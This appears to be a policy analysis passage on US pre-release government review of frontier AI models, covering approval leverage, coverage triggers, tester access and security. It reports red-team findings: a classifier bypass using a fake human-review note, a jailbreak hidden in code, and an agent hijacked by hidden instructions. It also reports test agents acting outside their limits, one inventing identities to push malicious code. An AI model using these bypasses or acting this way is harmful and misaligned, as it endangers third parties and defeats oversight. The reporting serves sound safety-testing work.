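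If a developer can't earn money from a model until officials approve it, officials can ask for concessions. They might begin with good intentions, by asking for safeguards against cyberweapons, but a later administration could ask why the model's answers contradict federal policy.

Loesel, however, argues against compulsory approval, not early access, and in the same article supports voluntary CAISI testing a few weeks before release. Someone could accept the whole argument and still want the government to see models early, on published terms, without the power to block their release.

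A second reply is that officials already have leverage without a permanent scheme. In the dispute over Mythos Preview, Transformer attributed this leverage to the threat of making a bad relationship worse. Ball makes a useful comparison with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), though he does not want an FDA for AI. The FDA can refuse a drug only for reasons Congress has listed. It must explain the refusal in writing, and the company can appeal within the agency and then in court. Similar rules would have entitled Anthropic to an explanation in June.

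But written limits need someone independent to enforce them, and that became harder in 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss the heads of most regulatory agencies at will. The lawyer Ben Rossen concluded, as thezvi reports, that this would cover any new commission with power to license or restrict AI models. Congress could still require stated reasons and deadlines, but it could not easily make the officials who apply them independent of the president. Ball proposes that elected officials decide how safe models must be, and that private technical bodies supervised by the government measure their safety.

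Courts might limit a permanent scheme too. Ball wants lawyers to look for cases that would establish the creation and use of frontier AI as protected expression under the First Amendment. thezvi doubts the argument would hold in practice, since governments already regulate many things that are just as much like speech. If the argument succeeded, a licensing scheme would probably need clear standards, prompt decisions and judicial review, which are easier to build into a standing law than into a series of urgent requests.

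An article in Just Security makes the opposite criticism, that the US scheme gives officials too little power. It supports the order's plan for a government test of dangerous cyber capabilities but objects that the administration would not make the review binding. Whether it should be binding depends mostly on whether one fears the abuse Loesel describes more than the harm from a developer that refuses to take part. The terms can be fixed in advance whether or not the review is binding.

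### OpenAI's objection to a default

In June, OpenAI objected to government-managed access as a default, but it also wanted a repeatable process. Its complaint was about officials clearing customers one by one, which a standing framework does not have to include. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, OpenAI wants to build CAISI up into the government's central testing body, though it does not address whether CAISI should be able to halt a release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* notes that an OpenAI executive told Politico the company would push for mandatory evaluations.

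OpenAI argues that restricted access also keeps the best tools from defenders. Ball goes further, saying that developers can learn how to manage these models only by releasing them widely, probably with overly cautious safeguards at first, and then adjusting. This is a good argument against long periods of restricted access, but a weaker one against a few weeks, when a selected group of defenders can fix flaws that anyone could otherwise exploit on launch day. The benefit to that group still has to outweigh the harm to all the defenders left waiting, and nobody has published an estimate of either.

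### Large firms and outdated rules

Fixed rules could favour well-connected companies, just as critics say improvised access does. The "chokepoint" article in Just Security notes that the executive order asks agencies to design the framework with AI developers and mentions no other group. The order also doesn't define a trusted partner or specify how long that partner's privileged access will last, so a model could remain restricted to a small group indefinitely. The article predicts that leading firms will like this arrangement because they can influence officials, and argues that making it mandatory would only lock in their advantage.

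The first months of the US framework give some support to this fear. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), officials previewed the unpublished rules to selected companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. The companies that saw the rules could plan around them. Publishing the rules and setting an end date for privileged access would remedy this part of the problem. Publication would not reduce the cost of compliance, which weighs more on small developers, but a capability threshold would spare most of them that cost until they built a frontier model.

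Rules can also go out of date. The administration played down Mythos in April but suspended its successor in June, so a detailed rule written in April would probably have been wrong within ten weeks. A fixed test may also pass a model that is dangerous in some new way.

Several proposals try to avoid this by setting a fixed procedure and leaving the technical content open to revision. ARI's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, recommends basing pre-deployment evaluations on best practices from NIST and CAISI, which those bodies could presumably update. It would also make federal contracts depend on completing the evaluation and receiving approval, which brings back some of the leverage that Loesel fears. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* would have a new body, funded by industry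 and supervised by government, develop the standards. Developers would certify their own compliance before releasing a significantly more capable model. This should help the rules keep up with the technology, but large companies would be funding the body that checks them.

Defenders of case-by-case judgement can reply that no procedure anticipates everything. In June, officials were able to restore Mythos 5 for selected organisations while keeping Fable offline, and a rigid rule might have forced them to treat both models alike. A framework could preserve this valuable flexibility by letting officials choose among several responses. It could still settle in advance who decides, by what date, for what kinds of reasons and after consulting whom.

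A standing rule could require officials to get a technical assessment from CAISI before they restrict a model, or soon afterwards in an emergency. Ball thinks politicians are well placed to decide what is fair but badly placed to judge how dangerous a particular jailbreak is, especially when they are in a hurry and have a grudge against the company. By his account, which thezvi quotes, CAISI was under a stop-work order for most of the Fable dispute, although Axios reported that its director was holding technical meetings in Washington.

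## Which models and launches are covered

A standing framework needs a trigger, meaning a rule developers can use before launch to determine whether the government expects to see a model. A trigger that is too narrow can let a dangerous model reach the public without review, while one that is too broad can waste testers' time on harmless models and delay launches unnecessarily.

### How the US trigger works

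Executive Order 14409 uses a test of hacking ability. Section 3, in the Federal Register text, creates the following process:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified benchmark (a set of scored tests) for advanced cyber capabilities.
2. They set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model.
3. A developer can ask whether its model meets the threshold, even while the model is still under development.
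4. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other War Department officials.
5. Officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company has no right to see its own result.

The order's wording leaves some doubt about who sets the threshold. It gives the NSA director "such a determination" just after mentioning both the threshold and the designation of a model, so the director may make the final decision on both. Rosen and O'Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI*, a commentary from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, take the phrase to mean the designation of particular models.

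Developers can't opt out of being assessed, even if they refuse to take part. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, wrote in a post quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026): "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." He also objected that a company can neither see nor contest the benchmark. But the NSA can't test a model it doesn't have, so a company that stays away will probably avoid the label until after launch, when it is too late for early access.

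In August, officials showed companies the finished framework. People briefed on the meetings told Axios that it defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source (its developer keeps the parameters private), has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk".

"State of the art" could mean the single best model, or any model within some distance of the best. Either standard is relative, so a model that qualifies in April could fall outside the definition by December without changing. That is reasonable only if defenders have used the intervening months to repair their systems. "National security risk" might mean only the cyber risk that the order tells agencies to measure, or it might include biological weapons, for which the order creates no benchmark. DiMolfetta reported that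 the NSA's deputy director wants access to "all" models, which is broader than any of these readings.

The order doesn't include the condition that a model be closed-source. Axios' sources also expected the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced systems. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed coverage among the issues unresolved in the unpublished framework.

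### Training compute

Earlier rules relied on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. President Biden's 2023 order, since rescinded, required developers to report on models above 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act, which is in force, presumes that a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and requires risk assessments and safeguards for models that do. Neither rule was designed to give officials access to a model before launch, but an early-access framework could use either threshold.

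Engineers often estimate a model's training compute by multiplying its number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data, then by six. A model with one trillion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, which is nine times the European threshold and just under the old American one.

A compute threshold can give earlier warning than any capability test can, because developers plan large training runs months ahead and know early how much compute they will use. The EU can therefore ask for notice before the model exists. Providers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or expecting to meet it, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

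Compute is only a rough guide to danger, however. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe four ways to build a very capable model below a threshold:

- **Fine-tuning.** A developer trains an existing model further on chosen examples. This typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).
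- **Reuse.** A developer builds on other models, for instance by training a small model on a larger one's answers, which is called distillation.
- **Expansion.** A developer enlarges a trained model instead of starting again, saving perhaps 20% to 76% of the compute.
- **Heavier use.** A developer lets the finished model do far more computing on each task, such as by reasoning for longer or trying many answers.

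Regulators could partly close the expansion loophole by halving the threshold for expanded models, to 5 × 10²⁵ operations in the United States and 5 × 10²⁴ in the EU. Heavier use of computing to run a model is harder to deal with, because it adds nothing to training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos calculate that a model trained efficiently with 10²⁴ operations would normally use about 10¹¹ operations to produce each token, but a developer could raise that figure a thousandfold. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that the extra computing might let a system trained with 10²⁴ operations match one that needed 10²⁶. The American, European and British thresholds that Ansari compares all exclude computing after training.

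A fixed compute threshold also goes out of date, because ordinary models cross it as companies spend more and dangerous ones fall below it as training becomes more efficient. Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, starts at 10²⁶ and counts later fine-tuning toward the total. It would let officials raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it, so they could exempt harmless models but would need Congress to cover efficient, dangerous ones.

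European law partly addresses this problem because its 10²⁵ threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its size or data, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*. A provider whose model is above the threshold can contest the classification. If the Commission rejects its argument, the model is classified as a systemic risk from the moment it met the conditions, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), so contesting the classification doesn't delay it.

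### Measured capability

A capability trigger tests directly for dangerous abilities, so it can cover a small model that is unusually good at hacking and exempt a very large one that isn't. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use capability thresholds internally to trigger stronger security and limits on release. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the government benchmark a sturdier basis for review than the 2023 order.

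A biology model that could help someone make a pathogen would fall below the order's threshold if it couldn't hack anything. Theo Bearman, one of the experts in the commentary by Rosen and O'Brien, wants officials to also measure chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, as well as a model's ability to speed up AI research on its own. Otherwise the government might learn of those risks only after they appear.

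A model's skill is also different from its behaviour. UK AISI found that agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities and pressed a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. A benchmark that scores how well a model can attack when asked would miss much of this unrequested behaviour.

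Developers could also game a capability test by submitting an early version of the model, leaving out the tools that make it powerful, or training it to do badly on tasks that look like the benchmark. Axios reported that officials have asked companies for versions as close as possible to the public release, which would limit the use of early versions. Keeping the questions secret makes it harder to train for the test, but also harder for honest developers to predict the result. Publishing the threshold in general terms, with sample tasks, would help honest developers without revealing the questions.

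OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 below its own Critical level for cybersecurity, yet officials restricted the model for its cyber capabilities. Neither side was necessarily wrong, since a company deciding when to hold a model back and a government deciding when to examine one could sensibly set different capability thresholds for the same skill. The threshold for early access alone should be lower than the one for blocking a release.

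### The size of the developer

Regulators could instead choose companies and ask to see whatever those companies launch. Ball and Ramakrishnan (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) argue that rules for large frontier developers would help officials understand new risks better than rules tied to particular models. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that thresholds written before reasoning models, which receive extensive further training after their initial training, would have missed them even though they were plainly at the frontier. A company-based rule would have covered them because their developers were already well known.

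Which developers a framework covers depends on the threshold it uses. California's vetoed SB 1047 used a training-cost threshold of $100 million for models, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The draft Great American AI Act added a revenue threshold for developers, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes. But a revenue threshold would miss a new lab that has raised billions from investors and has nothing to sell. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the later FRONTIER bill, calls this gap the "Ilya loophole".

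The FRONTIER bill sorts developers into three levels. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer. A "large" one also has revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion over three years. A "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion. Roughly five companies are very large, by the post's count. The bill combines the figures of affiliated companies, so a developer can't avoid the thresholds by splitting itself up, and it counts spending regardless of its accounting classification.

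The bill fixes the loophole for the lowest level but not for the "large" level, so the post is only partly right to credit it with the fix. The "large" level requires both revenue and spending, so a laboratory that spent $4 billion and earned nothing would have only the basic duties, such as reporting serious incidents, and would avoid the annual audit. Using a spending test alone for the "large" level would close the loophole.

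A developer-based trigger has a bigger weakness because it misses a small company that fine-tunes somebody else's model into a powerful hacking tool but covers every minor product from a large company. It also needs a rule for which of a company's many releases the government wants to see.

### What counts as a major launch

Companies choose their own version numbers, so a framework can't rely on names to identify a major launch. A more useful definition is any new use of a model that could make a dangerous capability stronger, or available to more people, than it was at the last government review. This definition would apply differently to each kind of release.

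The framework would cover any new model trained from scratch that met its trigger. For a new version of a reviewed model, the developer could rerun agreed tests and notify the government if the scores had risen by more than a set amount. The developer should compare the scores with those of the last version that officials reviewed. Otherwise it could make ten small updates, none large enough to require notice, and end up with a very different model.

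Specialised variants need particular care because they take little compute to make. Under EU guidelines, someone who modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier can't know that figure and the original poses systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the original compute, so this rule would miss almost every variant, including one trained only to find software flaws. A version with fewer safeguards, such as Mythos 5, should count too.

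A model that only answers questions can't do much damage to a network, but it might if its developer gave it a command line, a long memory and permission to work for days. The FRONTIER Act addresses such changes through the term "substantial modification", which means a significant change in how a developer deploys a model that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples include adding a feature, offering a new way to fine-tune the model and releasing the parameters.

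Internal use is the hardest case. In his commentary with Rosen, Joe O'Brien points out that companies use their best models internally long before release, partly to speed up their own research, and may never release some of them. He wants the NSA's benchmark to cover these models whatever the company plans to do with them. An internal model can harm outsiders, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

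The executive order only partly covers internal models. A developer can ask about a model under development, but the order counts the 30 days of government access back from a planned release to trusted partners, so a model with no planned release never reaches that stage. The FRONTIER bill excludes testing from its definition of deployment, but it would require large developers to report catastrophic risks from internal use, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), and would let the Commerce Secretary restrict that use in an emergency.

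A framework could count a model's first wide use inside the company as a launch, while excluding use by the small team that builds and tests it. Officials would then see the model earlier, though it may change a lot before its public release.

### Open-weight and foreign models

The August framework excludes open models and, according to Axios, states that nothing in it restricts them after release. On the day the White House told companies this, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said at the Black Hat security conference that the administration wanted American open-source AI to win "preferential adoption by planet Earth", Nextgov reported.

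The administration promotes these models because they are cheaper, researchers can study them, and organisations can run them without sending private data to an outside company. The United States also gains influence if they become the world's standard. A month of review might also burden smaller American developers while their Chinese competitors release models without waiting.

These are good reasons to have American open models, but weaker reasons to keep the government from seeing them early. A developer can't recall an open-weight model once it is public, and users can often strip out its safeguards with further training. A government warning could therefore prevent release only if it came before publication, and the framework excludes these models during that period too.

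The exclusion also lets a developer avoid review by publishing its model's parameters. The leading closed developers are unlikely to do this because they earn money by keeping the parameters private. A company further behind has less to lose by publishing and might welcome avoiding the delay of a review.

The framework seems poorly suited to Chinese models, because a voluntary American scheme can't make a Chinese company hand over an unreleased model. It depends on companies wanting good relations with Washington, and a person familiar with the discussions told Axios that "China doesn't care about that". Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* also quotes Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, who said the framework was never the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen, advanced open models from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba.

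Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the two groups overlap heavily. He thought the administration seemed more afraid of a few closed American companies dominating AI than of Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, expected the exclusion to give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". However, reviewing American open models would not remove any advantage Chinese developers gain from skipping review, and might increase it.

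Officials have considered other tools for Chinese models. One was an order letting American companies host the models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Others were an advisory against using the models and the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would effectively cut off American access without a licence. These measures could reduce legitimate use in the United States but would have little effect on a criminal abroad with a downloaded copy.

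The government can still test foreign and open-weight models once they are public, as CAISI did with DeepSeek. That is too late to give hospitals and banks a head start, but the government can use the results to tell them what attackers now have. For American open-weight developers, a short voluntary review before publication would be more useful, and the executive order itself does not rule it out.

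### Six invented models

The triggers are easier to compare on the same examples. Suppose officials face these six models, whose developers' finances cover the past three years:

- **Flagship:** a closed American model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and highly capable in cyber and biology. Its developer earned $8 billion and spent $15 billion on AI.
- **Small sibling:** a closed, distilled model from the same company, trained with 8 × 10²⁴ operations and not dangerous.
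- **Cyber variant:** a closed hacking tool from a start-up that has spent $40 million. The start-up fine-tuned the small sibling with 5 × 10²² more operations.
- **Open-weight rival:** an American model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and highly capable in cyber. Its developer earned $200 million and spent $3 billion.
- **Foreign model:** a closed Chinese model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and highly capable in cyber. Its developer earned $500 million and spent $2 billion.
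- **Internal-only model:** an American model trained with 4 × 10²⁶ operations that can do AI research and hack with little supervision. Its developer spent $4 billion and earned nothing.

In the compute columns, each threshold applies to every model, wherever its developer is based. The last column uses the FRONTIER bill's test for a large developer, which also requires the developer to have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

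| Model | US definition reported in August | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁵ operations | Dangerous in cyber, biology or autonomy | Large developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Small sibling | No | No | No | No | Yes, though harmless |
| Cyber variant | Unclear: state of the art in one skill only | No | No | Yes | No |
| Open-weight rival | No, because it is open | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
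| Foreign model | Yes on paper, but its developer won't volunteer | No | Yes | Yes | No, because its training used fewer than 10²⁶ operations |
| Internal-only model | Yes on paper, but no release is planned | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, because it has no revenue |

Measured capability gives the best results, covering the five dangerous models and exempting the harmless one, but the example assumes accurate tests and access to every model. Officials couldn't test the internal-only model without its developer's help, and they would probably see the foreign one only after release. Compute and spending are cruder measures, but officials can use them earlier. A framework could use them to decide which developers should give notice, and capability tests to decide which models need a full review. It would still need a way for someone to report a case like the cyber variant, which only the capability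 test clearly covers.

### Who should apply the test

How well a capability trigger works depends on the people who measure the capability. Under the executive order, the NSA helps write the benchmark and its director decides which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu argues that this leaves no outside expert to catch mistakes. An error could delay a harmless model or let a dangerous one through. Developers may also be less willing to volunteer if they can't check that the NSA treats competitors alike.

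Liu proposes having federally funded research and development centres do the testing. These are research institutions, usually run by universities or non-profits, that work for government agencies under long-term contracts. The four candidates are MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings and experience with classified cyber work, and their contracts limit outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money.

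Agencies would still write the benchmark. When a developer volunteered a model, the Defense Department would assign one of the centres, which would test the model in isolation and keep full records. The centre would write a classified report on whether the model exceeded each standard or fell short of it, or whether the result was undetermined. The NSA director would use the report to make the final decision. Federal agencies buy cloud services in a similar way, with outside assessors checking security and officials deciding whether to accept the risk.

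The Federation of American Scientists memo gives rough costs:

- $30 million to $75 million in the first year, for facilities, hiring and computing;
- $20 million to $50 million in each later year;
- 38 to 58 staff-years of work, of which 20 to 30 would go to testing and the rest to secure infrastructure and reports;
- 15 to 30 evaluations a year at first.

At those rates, each evaluation would cost about $0.7 million to $3.3 million after the first year. The staffing would use less than 1% of the 6,053 staff-years that Congress allows the Defense Department to assign to such centres. Liu describes the staffing estimate as very general and hypothetical, and suggests a one-year pilot if full funding isn't available. According to the memo, another organisation would also add time for coordination, but the memo doesn't estimate how much. If that time came out of the 30 days, testers would have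 less time to test the model.

The plan would make the testers more independent of AI companies than of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors the centres. The centres could show people with clearance to read their reports that officials had ignored a test result, but they would have no authority to change a badly designed benchmark. Liu accepts that the centres are "not perfectly insulated" and that government auditors have criticised how agencies oversee them, but considers the arrangement much better than the present one.

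CAISI is an obvious alternative, but Liu doubts it has the budget or staff to test enough models within 30 days, and thinks the order's drafters wanted to keep authority with national security agencies. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* suggests creating a federally funded centre under the Commerce Department that could evaluate models. This centre would be further from the NSA's control, but the government would have to set it up first. The four existing centres could start with the staff and secure buildings they already have.

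## How government testers get the model and what they examine

Any tester first needs the developer to provide access to the unreleased model. More access lets testers learn more about the model, but it also lets a thief who breaks into their systems steal more of it.

### Four ways to hand over a model

Testers can use the model through the developer's own interface, sending prompts to the company's servers and reading the answers much as a paying customer would. The weights (the model's parameters) stay on the developer's machines, and the company can cut off access at any time. Testers see how the model will respond to the public, including when it refuses. But the developer may be able to read their questions, which is a problem if the questions are classified.

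A developer can give testers a version of the model with few or no safeguards so that refusals don't block their tests. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave both institutes a range of versions, from unprotected to fully protected. Testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against stronger and stronger defences. They could also see the scores from Anthropic's classifiers, so they could tell whether a change to an attack had helped. The main danger is that someone could steal a login and ask an unprotected model for help with a real attack.

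An agency can instead run a copy of the model in its own secure facility. It can then ask the model secret questions and check the answers against intelligence, without showing the developer the questions or the intelligence. But the government has to protect the copy from spies and its own staff. The copy may also become outdated, because the developer will probably keep improving the model after handing it over.

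Testers learn most if they have the weights in a form they can inspect and change. They can then study the model's internal activity as it runs, and train it further to find out how easily someone could remove its safeguards or strengthen a dangerous skill. These tests best show what a thief could do with a stolen copy, but giving testers the weights creates another copy that could be stolen. Anthropic doesn't list the weights among the things it gave government testers, and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) doesn't list them either.

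### The RUSI access–risk matrix

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, rate the risks of different kinds of access. They wrote the paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, after three workshops and other consultations that involved 39 experts in all. It uses three levels of access from earlier work by Jacob Charnock and colleagues:

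- **AL1, or black-box access:** testers see the model's answers and basic documentation.
- **AL2, or grey-box access:** testers also get some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word, and may be able to fine-tune the model.
- **AL3, or white-box access:** testers get the weights, the training data and the developer's internal documents.

The matrix has eight rows for kinds of access, such as asking the model questions or changing its weights, and eight columns for risks, such as theft. Each cell's rating is high if an attack would be much harder without that kind of access, medium if the access makes the threat meaningfully worse, and low if the access contributes only indirectly.

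Hurel and colleagues considered private evaluators and independent researchers, not government testers. Their ratings are still useful here because many technical ways to steal or misuse a model are the same whoever employs the tester. The table matches each form of handover to the nearest row in the matrix. It splits access to the weights in two because the matrix rates reading and changing them separately. It omits one risk, that someone learns enough about a model to build a similar one. A dash means the matrix gives no rating.

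| Form of access | Nearest row in the matrix | Model theft | Tampering with the model | Getting past safeguards | Harmful use | Accidental leak | Stolen logins | Access that outlasts the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's interface | Query and inference (AL1–AL2) | Medium | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Version with reduced safeguards | Query and inference (AL1–AL2) | Medium | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
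| Copy in a government facility | Compute and inference infrastructure (AL2–AL3) | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Weights, read only | Model internals, read (AL2–AL3) | High | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Weights, with permission to change them | Model internals, write (AL2–AL3) | Medium | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |

Even the developer's interface carries a medium risk of theft, because someone could train a rival model on a large number of its answers.

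The version with reduced safeguards has the same ratings only because the matrix has no separate row for it. Its rating for harmful use should probably be higher, since a thief would have few safeguards to bypass.

The medium rating for theft from a government facility assumes an indirect attack on the hardware, such as working out secrets from the signals a machine gives off. If the facility's staff could copy the model file, the risk would be high, as in the row below. Hurel and colleagues recommend secure hardware on which people can run a model but not export it, which would help keep the risk at medium.

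Test results need protection too. The matrix rates the risk of accidentally leaking them as high, and a list of a model's weaknesses would be useful to an attacker even without the model.

The ratings are expert judgements that the paper calls indicative, and some of the threats are still theoretical. Google supported the work and has an interest in how much access outsiders get. But the ratings don't simply favour developers, since the paper argues against blanket restrictions and for matching the controls to each test.

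### Security terms in the US framework

The executive order, as published in the Federal Register, subjects government access to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. It leaves the details to the framework. People briefed on the framework told Axios that it limits which employees can use a model during the review and requires high-security storage and detailed logs of who uses the model.

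High-security storage suggests that the government will hold a copy of the model. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, also expects the federal government to receive a pre-release copy through the review. But the order mentions only "access", which a developer could provide through its own interface.

Those terms match several of the RUSI paper's recommendations. Hurel and colleagues also recommend logins that expire automatically, hardware security keys, a duty to report breaches and a requirement to destroy data, none of which appears in Axios' account. Expiring logins would be especially useful for a copy in a government facility, where the matrix rates the risk of lingering access as high.

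Axios also reported that officials from several parts of the administration will take part in the review. This could bring in more expertise, but it makes the limit on staff harder to keep.

The order's mention of "use" could matter a great deal to developers, because a clear limit on use would stop an agency from keeping a test model for its own operations. A log would only record that the agency had done so. The order gives companies no rights they can enforce in court, so a developer would probably want the limit in a separate agreement.

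### What the testers look for

Government testers mainly examine what dangerous things a model can do and whether its safeguards stop people from using those abilities. OpenAI says CAISI has tested its models' abilities in cybersecurity, chemistry, biology and other areas that matter to national security. In April 2026, OpenAI gave CAISI and UK AISI a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, so they could test its abilities and safeguards, according to the company's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026).

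One example of a capability test is UK AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, which began with "capture the flag" tasks. In these tasks, a model has to break into a deliberately flawed system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. UK AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

These tasks test one skill at a time, so the institute also used "The Last Ones", its simulation of a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, The Decoder reports. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The testers set a limit of 100 million tokens, and results were still improving at that point, so an attacker who used more tokens might do better.

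UK AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the same simulation in six of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, luck could easily explain the rise from three to six. But in three of 10 attempts, the newer version also finished "Cooling Tower," a simulation no model had finished before. This supports the administration's request for models close to their final form, since a test of an early version can understate what the released model can do.

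The simulations are easier than many real attacks because they use small networks with no defenders, and the model starts with a way in. The results are therefore a better guide to how the model would perform against a neglected office network than against a well-guarded bank.

### What developers changed

Tests of safeguards have led to more visible changes than tests of capability. From May 2025, UK AISI attacked OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave the testers models with some protections removed, unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, internal policies, and the reasoning of the models that monitor users. It also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The teams met roughly once a week, and OpenAI changed the safeguards as the testers found problems.

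The testers produced more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI retrained some of its classifiers and fixed settings that had let harmful inputs and outputs through unchecked. By the end of testing, a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques, and developing one set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user before they finished.

Testers working with Anthropic found they could get past early classifiers by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the material. They also built a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful conversations in code. Anthropic patched the first problem but redesigned the safeguards in response to the second, because a patch would have stopped only that version of the attack.

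CAISI found a different kind of weakness in ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites on a person's behalf. Early access had helped CAISI's staff understand the system, but they found the flaws in July 2025 by attacking the released product, so a review that ended at launch would have missed the attack. They identified two software vulnerabilities that at first seemed useless to an attacker, then combined them with hidden instructions that hijacked the agent. The attack worked about half the time and could let someone control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

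These accounts come from the developers, who chose what to publish and had reason to present the cooperation as a success. The accounts are still fairly persuasive because the developers admit specific, embarrassing flaws. But they don't give success rates for the same attacks before and after the fixes, so outsiders can't measure how much safer the products became.

### Keeping the model inside the test

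Testers also have to protect the outside world from the model. In July 2026, models reached real outside systems during tests by UK AISI and by Irregular, a private testing company. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, UK AISI had given its agents internet access and turned off some safety filters to learn what a real attacker could do. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) counts 19 actions outside the test's limits, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

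OpenAI (2026) says the UK test began on 25 July and that the institute noticed the problem three days later, when its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. Staff then contained it within about an hour. At Irregular, a configuration mistake connected a supposedly isolated test to the internet. The fictional target shared its name with a real website, and an OpenAI model broke into that website.

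UK AISI's agents went outside the test partly because it hadn't told them what they could not do online. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that some did so even when they had the instructions they needed to finish the test properly.

The RUSI matrix is less helpful here because it concentrates on human attackers and human mistakes. The logs reported in the US framework have a similar gap, since a record of who used a model would not necessarily show what the model did next. Testers therefore also need to watch the model's actions as they happen and be able to stop it. UK AISI plans to add such monitoring. Testing without an internet connection would be safer still but less realistic, although testers could restore some realism by copying common hacking tools into the closed network beforehand.

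### Staff, money and expertise

CAISI is much smaller than its British counterpart, UK AISI. Gold, in *‘It feels like early COVID’*, puts CAISI's staff at roughly 30 and UK AISI's at about three times that. The Associated Press report on ABC News says CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's funding at about $15 million because it includes half of a two-year federal loan. It puts the British figure at almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply UK AISI has roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

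The output of CAISI and UK AISI is harder to compare. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, while UK AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. One model can receive several evaluations, so CAISI's total doesn't show that it did more. Transformer notes that the developers' published documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have found some that remain secret. In June, officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

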